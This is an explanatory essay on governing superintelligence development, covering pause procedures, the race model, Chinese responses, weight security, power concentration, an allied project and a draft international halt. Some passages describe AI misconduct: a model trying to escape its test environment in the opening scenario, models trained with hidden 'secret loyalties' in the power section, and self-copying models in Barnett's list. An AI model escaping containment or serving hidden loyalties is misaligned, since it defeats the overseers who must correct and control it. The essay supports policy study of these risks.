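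Suppose an engineer sees signs that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. She contacts a designated colleague, whose job is to stop the run when asked. He has had no contact with the model, so it can't have persuaded him to refuse. Within an hour, she sends her reasons to the auditors and the risk team. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior official hear about it a few hours later. The run can resume only if the engineers present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would be acceptably safe) and a supermajority of the board accepts it.

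The board would be a clear improvement on the Atomic Energy Commission, whose outside experts could only advise. Hastings-Woodhouse takes her rules for appointing members partly from the board that has examined nuclear weapons plants since 1988. The president would nominate experts, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than three of the five seats. Her board could also forbid things, which the nuclear board cannot do. It would still be fragile if the president could dismiss members for how they voted.

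She acknowledges that a spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse her second feature by repeatedly stopping the work with false alarms. She would accept some of that risk, because a dangerous system might leave very little time to respond, but would limit it by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Toyota has had a similar rule for decades, which lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it.

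The seventh feature, a hard limit on speed, may be the hardest to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes it because she calculates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A team of 100 reviewers would then have to grow to 3,000 or let AI systems check each other. A project that thought it was losing to China would be under great pressure to lift the limit.

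She also accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to stop at some point and wait for better science, perhaps for years. Stopping would be right, but in 2024 the commission wanted a project "dedicated to racing". A government that had spent trillions of dollars to get ahead of China would need unusual self-control to obey a board's order to wait.

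### What a merger does to the race

Supporters of centralisation expect one project to be more careful than several because it has fewer rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, provide a simple mathematical model for testing this idea. It has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
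- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

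In an example with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth about 0.9 to that team, so the extra percentage point raises its expected payoff by about 0.009. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

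Both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, a team that cuts another 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and loses 0.005, so neither has a reason to go lower. The winner's AI then causes a disaster half the time, although both teams would have been better off staying at 0.9.

For any number of teams without this information, the result is:

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), and the probability of disaster = 1 − μ / (*e* × *n*)

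If μ is at least as large as *e* × *n*, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

A merger reduces the danger only if it reduces *e* × *n*, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of projects. Suppose there are five labs in the world, four American and one Chinese, with an enmity of 0.4. If the American labs merge and nothing else changes, the risk falls from 50% to zero. But if the two remaining projects regard each other as mortal enemies, enmity rises to 1 and the risk is 50% again. Enmity could plausibly rise after a merger. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but it is hard to imagine similar support between an American military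 project and a Chinese one.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI projects. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything and that precautions always slow a project down. The model is most useful for identifying what supporters of a merger need to show, namely that hostility between the remaining projects would not rise enough to cancel the benefit.

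The model also has the surprising result that the risk of disaster in the example rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capability. The leader can then take only as much care as its lead allows, and in a random pair the average lead is a third of the maximum capability. This counts against giving a project an intelligence office. But Hastings-Woodhouse has a good historical reason for wanting one, since several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. The model leaves out mistaken beliefs, so it can't be used to judge whether accurate intelligence is better than a false alarm.

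Another argument for merging, which the model doesn't capture, is that the least careful project can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose each of five labs has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. Real labs use similar tests and would probably make some of the same mistakes, which narrows the gap.

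A single project would also lose the benefit of rivals looking for its mistakes. Forethought suggests that competing labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. Amazon did something similar to the former when it tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and issued a warning. That warning may have exaggerated the danger, but outsiders couldn't even try a secret national project's model.

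Forethought thinks a merger could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it and leave more time to pause. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might shorten it, and China might respond by merging its own labs, probably faster. For political reasons, a project founded to beat China would also be harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

A newer model supports the same conclusion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states that each decide whether to race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. Both states have the strongest incentive to race when they are almost level. A state with a long lead may rationally pause, although its rival may then race to overtake it. On this model, an American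 merger helps if it creates a long lead, but loses much of its value if China copies it.

### How China might react

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main assumption of those who want to race, that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. China's leaders could make the same assumption. If they believed an American project was about to make their nuclear deterrent useless, they might attack its data centres or the factories that make its chips before it succeeded.

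This creates a dilemma about spying. If China can steal the project's work, it keeps pace and the project gains little. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and think none of them helps the case for racing:

- China's leaders haven't understood what superintelligence could do. Then they aren't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
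- The United States hides its progress. This would be very difficult, because a project that size uses huge amounts of electricity and hires well-known researchers.
- China expects to have a good chance of winning. Then the race is close, and the Americans have no spare lead to spend on safety.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to interfere. They argue that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, rivals would sabotage its projects, which could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

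But a covert attack might not work, and an open one would be extremely dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry that an AI race could turn into a war in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

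Past attacks on nuclear programmes give a little evidence of how rivals might respond to a national AI project. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 a computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, but decided against it. Covert sabotage of a national AI project therefore seems likely, and bombing much less so. These precedents may not hold, however, because none of the earlier targets threatened to make a nuclear power defenceless.

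A government might decide to race even if it took the danger seriously. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad, so they go ahead. Their decision depends on the 20% figure, which an American project could itself raise by persuading Beijing that it had no choice but to race.

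Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and so far the public record supports them. They add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, which benefit from it. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. The United States would have to win without provoking an attack, then persuade or defeat Beijing without losing or giving up too much, and have a government that wants to use the time for safety. The plan could fail at any of these points, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain in detail how to prevent that.

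### Protecting the weights

The evidence for government involvement is strongest on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the frontier labs as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The public can't check most of what might lie behind this judgement, but there have been real cases. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that without government help, private labs may be unable to stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights.

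Model weights are easier to protect from theft than research ideas. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send them out of the building in about four and a half hours. If the lab limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than 18 days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. But an employee can remember a research idea, such as one that makes training twice as efficient. The Manhattan Project had guards, fences and censors, and Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

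The government could provide security measures that a company can't, such as armed protection, intelligence about foreign spies and much deeper background checks, but its own security record is mixed. In 2015 officials disclosed that hackers they linked to China had taken the records of more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office, including files from security investigations.

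None of this shows that the labs have to merge. Forethought argues that the government could secure several projects itself, or require them to meet a high security standard at their own expense. The Pentagon's vetting of Anthropic was a step in that direction. One project would have fewer separate systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target, and spying on it would probably start earlier. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating everything in one place makes a military attack easier.

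If a centralised project sold nothing, rivals could no longer distil its models by collecting their answers, which would be a clear gain in security. However, the public couldn't use the best models either.

Good security might also gain less time than Aschenbrenner hopes. Open-weight models already match the hacking ability of closed ones within months. Some open-weight developers probably learned from the closed models, so better security might lengthen that gap, but other labs can also make the same discoveries independently.

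### Power inside the project

Aschenbrenner thinks private control of superintelligence would threaten democracy more than a government project would, because the head of a company that had it might be able to overthrow the government. Elected governments already control armies that could do this, and courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained their use. The labs' own governance has a worse record. OpenAI's board, which had a duty to humanity instead of shareholders, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the board left.

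That is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but a weaker one against leaving it to several competing companies that the government regulates. Forethought thinks merging the companies into one project would concentrate power in three ways. The project would have no American rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. People outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, because the project would no longer need to compete for customers. It would also work more closely with the government, which would combine two centres of power.

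Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that the head of a private lab could stage a coup without his employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government project. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, from soldiers to clerks, and any of them could refuse or warn somebody. The Atomic Energy Commission's critics depended on such people. AI systems doing the same jobs would not leak documents unless someone had built them to.

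Automated staff could refuse some orders. Present models already turn down many requests, and Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier would. But the people who might give an illegal order could also control the training. They could train the model not to object, or give it what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Outside experts might find a secret loyalty if they could examine the model, but in a secret project the only people able to examine it might be those who put the loyalty there.

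Hastings-Woodhouse leaves most of this problem outside her design. She does want a plan for an attempted coup from within, including an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That might stop a rebellious manager, but it wouldn't help much if the president, who commands the military, were misusing the system.

Forethought suggests limiting what the project may do. The project could train the basic models and test their safety, then share slightly weaker versions with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve some competition and give outsiders useful tools. But Forethought admits it has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits. Without the pressure that forces companies to compete, the project would share its models only while its leaders chose to keep the rule. Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership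 would avoid a government monopoly but could leave a few founders in control.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Its researchers are very unsure, and their conclusion rests partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who put it at 50%, and believed that one project would be much more careful than several, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship. However, the belief that one project would be more careful is one of the weakest parts of the case for centralisation.

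No government has yet used AI to seize power, so this argument too rests mainly on reasoning. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers a little evidence of how officials behave, and the public learned the details only because a company separate from the government could sue. In a merged project, anyone who objected would be a government employee or contractor bound by secrecy. Congress could still cut the project's funding, but only if its members knew enough about the project to see a reason to.

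## Proposals for governments to act together: a shared project or a halt

A national superintelligence project would leave every other government to copy it, sabotage it or wait for the result. Two detailed proposals would have governments act together instead. One is for an AI project that the United States would share with its allies, and the other is for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

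### A project shared by allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies such as Britain and Japan, and the leading AI and chip companies. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a large computing cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. If that pilot went well, they would build bigger clusters and merge the remaining private and national projects into one centralised project for the alliance, perhaps by selling the best chips only to the partnership.

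Allies could share the cost, which Belfield thinks could reach hundreds of billions of dollars for a single cluster by 2030. They also control parts of the chip supply chain that the United States needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

Belfield compares this partnership with projects run by companies and by a single government, using seven tests. A rank of 1 is the best.

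| Test | What it asks | Companies | One government | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Do people accept the project as fair, and does it share the benefits widely? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Can it keep thieves away from its models? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Does it hold a system back until tests show that it is aligned? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Does it avoid a harmful race? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
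| Peaceful | Does it avoid provoking a conflict? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | Would its leaders struggle to turn the AI against other people's rights? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | Could it actually happen? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Companies come last on the first three tests because they compete for customers, answer to investors and can't match a state's defences against spies. A single government has the best security, but Belfield expects rivals to fear its project most. He ranks the alliance first on five tests, mainly because it would involve several democracies and have a clear lead over its competitors.

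These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate he considers unsettled. His account of who would be in charge weakens some of them. He considers giving each country a vote, or weighting votes by money, but thinks either could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects Washington to make the decisions and notify or consult the others. American security agencies would also guard the cluster. An ally that objected to a dangerous training run could complain or leave, but couldn't stop it. The threat to leave has some force while allies control the chip supply, although Belfield accepts that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against China.

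Older joint ventures gave their members more say. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, charges its member states according to national income and gives each of them one vote on its council. That suits a laboratory that publishes its results and does no military work, but Belfield thinks frontier AI is too useful to armies for the same openness. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network, tied votes to money. The American member, Comsat, began with 61% of the shares and votes. Western European countries together had about 30%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had most of the rest. A major decision needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States could block any major decision but could not make one alone. An agreement in force from 1973 based shares on each member's use of the network and capped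 any member's votes at 40%. An AI partnership with Intelsat's original rules would keep the American veto but require some allied consent for major decisions, such as starting a much larger training run.

### Inspectors and chip controls

Belfield proposes three sets of rules around the project, starting with national regulation. A company would have to report a large training run in advance, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. It would also have to meet security standards, let auditors check how its data centres are used, and pass independent tests before releasing a model.

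An International AI Agency would then set common standards and check that companies and data centres met them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear material. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because AI chips go out of date within a few years. Members would keep a register of chips and could check a chip's location by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply, which would take slightly longer if someone had smuggled the chip to a distant country.

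Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would have a dual mandate. The Atomic Energy Commission's record is a reason for caution about this, though the conflict between the two mandates would be milder because the agency would not build AI itself. Speed is a bigger problem. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its members did not agree on a model for full inspections until the early 1970s.

Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside these arrangements, and he considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that Beijing would fear an allied project less than a purely American one, because Washington would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret with so many partners. The partners could also show China some of their safety tests. But they would be denying China chips while pooling their own to build something it lacked, and Beijing could easily see that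 as encirclement. In the race model, the partnership would reduce the number of projects but might not reduce the enmity between the rest.

### A draft agreement to halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that researchers in an allied project would know no more about how to align a superintelligence than those in a private one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group known for arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Their draft agreement would stop work on superintelligence until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which they think could take decades.

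An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under it would track chips, review training runs and define forbidden research. Other countries could join the agreement, and the two founders could admit some of them to the council.

The main limits apply to the total number of operations used in training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
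| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance and hands over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the technical body grants an exemption for something like medical technology |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

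These limits are very low by current standards. Even Apertus, the Swiss public model, used six times as much training compute as the ban would allow. The threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk is ten times the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year.

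To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, move it into a declared facility and register it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Private owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and power meters. They would also check network traffic, because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

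The sixteen-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Limits on compute would fail if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week.

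Governments would check this part of the agreement by interviewing AI researchers, monitoring where they worked and protecting whistleblowers, including with asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, which makes these checks possible. The restrictions would still be an extraordinary control on science, because a mathematician with an idea for training AI might have to report it to the government and keep it from her colleagues.

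A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. If it then started a forbidden project, members could attack it as they could any other country.

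### How governments could lose the choice

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for this. Governments that want a halt later may be too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could make AI much harder or impossible to restrain, and judges how easily governments could undo each one. Barnett co-wrote the draft agreement, so he starts from the view that a halt may be necessary.

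| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms. New kinds of AI that need little training compute. The creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. The release of such a model. The release of a model that can copy itself and survive without human help |
| Difficult | Existing chips become too scattered to find. New chip production escapes tracking. Developers learn to train across many small sites. Research limits fail. Society comes to depend on AI. World politics changes, for example through a war between the United States and China |
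| Reversible | Developers learn to fool chip monitors. AI companies gain political influence. Governments refuse inspections. Governments are unwilling to punish violations |

Creating a dangerous model is hard to reverse because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no known method can prove to a rival that a lab has deleted them all. Once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, as well as the few large ones that could train it.

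Barnett defines a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enormous harm itself or can substantially help to build one that does. The second part matters now because AI companies already use AI to build their next models, though this doesn't prove that any lab has crossed Barnett's line. He argues that nobody knows where the line is and that governments may learn of it only after a lab has crossed it. He also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold drop would take about four years at the lower rate and less than 14 months at the higher one.

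He recommends five steps that would keep a halt possible without starting one:

1. Find out where AI chips are, stop smuggling and require new chips to report their location. Small users would rent computing time from large data centres instead of buying chips.
2. Keep advanced chip production in a few countries by controlling exports of the machinery.
3. Pay for research into monitors that can tell training from ordinary use and can withstand tampering by a state.
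4. Make labs report their models' abilities, their accidents and their stocks of chips, and protect employees who raise concerns.
5. Have the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are and how capable their internal models have become.

Most of these steps cost little compared with what governments and labs already spend on AI, and they would be useful even if nobody wanted a halt. Belfield's chip agreement needs a similar register, and a national regulator could use the accident reports. The second step, export controls, is the most doubtful. The controls slow China's chipmaking, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors might never see, and they make the cooperation in the fifth step harder to get.

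Governments could also do more about open-weight models, which the American testing framework exempts.

### Objections and replies

A government could agree to a halt and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. That treaty had no inspectors, whereas the draft halt would have many. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find a data centre with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, so the draft's 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce.

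However, someone cheating with a few chips could not do much with today's methods. A training run the size of xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take around 16 years on 1,000 hidden H100s. It would take about 19 months on 10,000, but a site that big would probably be found. The halt is therefore fairly safe against small-scale cheating while the research limits hold, but would be much less so if someone secretly discovered a far more efficient method.

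A more basic weakness of the draft is that inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' spies to fill the gap, and a refusal would arouse suspicion. Even so, an agreement that depends above all on these two countries should not let either of them refuse an inspection.

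The draft would allow one government to bomb another's data centre because of what it believed was happening inside. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and the activity in a data centre is easier to misread than the activity in a weapons factory. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, and a training run isn't an attack in any ordinary sense.

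Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would attack anyway, and that written rules would restrain them. An attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and could not use the attack to change a government or take territory. Those limits are worth having, but the threat of attack would work mainly against weaker countries, because neither the United States nor China could bomb the other without risking nuclear war. The two countries would keep to the halt only while each feared superintelligence more than it feared the other.

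A long halt would delay any gains in medicine and prosperity from more capable general AI systems, though people could still use existing models and develop specialised ones. If, for illustration, those systems would prevent 2% of the roughly 60 million annual deaths worldwide, a 20-year halt would result in 24 million deaths that they would have prevented. If the halt removed a 1% risk of human extinction, it would save about 80 million people now alive on average, and far more if future generations count. If it removed only a 0.1% risk, it would save about 8 million on average and would look like a mistake unless future generations counted too.

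Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10% risk, a level at which a halt is clearly the better choice. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The estimates vary too widely to settle whether to halt, but they are high enough to justify the modest steps Barnett proposes.

The American and Chinese governments could amend the halt agreement by themselves, and their changes would bind every other member. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers and chips, especially where courts are weak. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could have unrivalled power. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does not explain why a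 country such as India should accept rules it cannot vote on. Giving more countries seats on the council would slow every decision.

The allied project would create the power that the halt is meant to prevent and leave Washington in charge of it. Belfield hopes that public debate in several countries would restrain the project. But the partners would have a strong incentive to keep its most important results secret, and allied parliaments would know only what their governments chose to share.

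### Diplomacy so far

No group of governments has adopted either design. The most specific recent agreement is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting.

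The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and warn each other about serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut a model down during training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But they agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate", and the declaration sets no deadlines. Stanciuc reports that the declaration has no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country without such standards. Less than a month later, Britain's business secretary rejected a legal duty to test models before release.

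At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to check risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He hopes to build on two existing UN bodies, a forum where every country can discuss AI and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence.

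Poorer countries also want access to the technology. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that can't afford their own. Such pools could fit Barnett's plan, because inspectors can watch a few shared data centres more easily than thousands of small buyers.

Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres cannot make any government join a framework, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.
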